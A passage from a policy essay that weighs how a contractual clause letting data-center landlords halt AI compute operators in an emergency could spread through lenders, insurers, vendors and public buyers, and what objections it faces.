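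A useful incentive also needs legal authority. In August 2026, PJM proposed letting large users connect without first securing enough new generation, provided that PJM could cut the uncovered part of their demand early in a shortage (Power Magazine, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*). The federal energy regulator rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Grid operators filed new proposals in November, some of them about flexible demand (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

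### Who could spread an AI clause fastest

| Who asks for the clause | How they could require it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large lenders | As a condition of new loans | Small operators borrow elsewhere or not at all |
| Guarantors | As a condition of support | Few small operators have a guarantor |
| Insurers | When a landlord renews its policy | They may prefer to exclude AI risks |
| Vendor partner programs | As a condition of membership or discounts | The vendor doesn't control the power |
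| Public buyers | In contracts with landlords and clouds | Some landlords have no government customers |

Insurers could probably reach small operators fastest, because they deal with the landlords that control the power, and commercial insurance policies usually last only a year. Insurers also have experience drafting contract terms, since the chairman of BIMCO's drafting team came from a shipping insurer and other insurers took part. A landlord that can change its use policy at any time, as Digital Realty can, could add a halt rule to that policy at its insurer's request, though it couldn't rewrite signed contracts that way. The rule could cover many small tenants within about a year, unless their signed contracts conflicted with it.

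Vendors can also change their terms quickly, as Broadcom did with VMware's cloud program within a few months of buying the company. Nvidia could require members of a partner program to rent only from landlords that accept the clause. But its customers would then have to take on a risk that buyers of AMD chips could avoid.

Lenders would be slower to accept halt terms, but they are necessary because only they can agree not to treat a halt as a default. Public buyers could help by paying a little more for space in buildings that run halt drills. To reduce the antitrust risk of a common template, landlords would need to decide separately whether to adopt it, or adopt it with government approval.

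### Objections

The clause could make borrowing more expensive. If lenders charged the example operator's special-purpose company an extra half a percentage point of interest, the company would pay about $150,000 more in the first year, or 0.6% of its revenue. That is affordable, and the increase might be smaller because the draft only delays principal payments. Lenders would have a better reason to object if the Agency could renew a halt indefinitely. Limiting payment delays to 60 days might reassure them, but the operator could then default during a longer emergency.

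Landlords might abuse the clause to remove a tenant with a cheap contract, and politicians might use it against a company they disliked. The outside certificate and the ban on reusing the space deal fairly well with abuse by landlords, but political abuse is harder to prevent. When the US government restricted Anthropic's two models, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. A contract can require written reasons, but only a statute can reliably give operators a quick appeal against the Agency.

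False alarms would be costly too. With a 10% annual chance of a mistaken three-day halt, the example operator would lose an expected $39,000 a year, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. Few operators would leave the business over that, but one mistaken halt of 200 operators would still be expensive. Requiring two officials to approve each certificate would reduce the risk of a mistake but add some delay.

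Customers could also move to clouds without the clause, at home or abroad. Ansari notes that rules for cloud providers also miss companies that run their own machines. The experience with electricity suggests that many operators would accept the clause in exchange for something valuable, such as cheaper insurance or earlier access to space. But someone planning to run a dangerous model would pay extra to avoid it, so a voluntary clause would miss some of the operators that matter most. A statute could cover every landlord in a country, but not those abroad.

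Old contracts are the slowest problem to fix. Even the Texas power-cut law applies only to connections made after 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If landlord contracts last ten years and end at a steady rate, only half will come up for renewal within five years. If half of the contracts had the clause, and landlords had a register and regular drills, they could stop about 77 of 200 operators within a day under the earlier estimate's other assumptions, compared with 146 under a public order. A shared amendment like the banks' could speed this up, but only for companies willing to sign.

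Perez recalls the voluntary group that fought the Conficker computer worm from 2008. One member said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A statute could override old contracts, protect landlords from customers who never signed the clause, and keep a halt in force after an operator files for bankruptcy. It would still need much of the same detail as a contract about payments, notice and restarting. Companies that had already practiced under a contract could follow the statute sooner.
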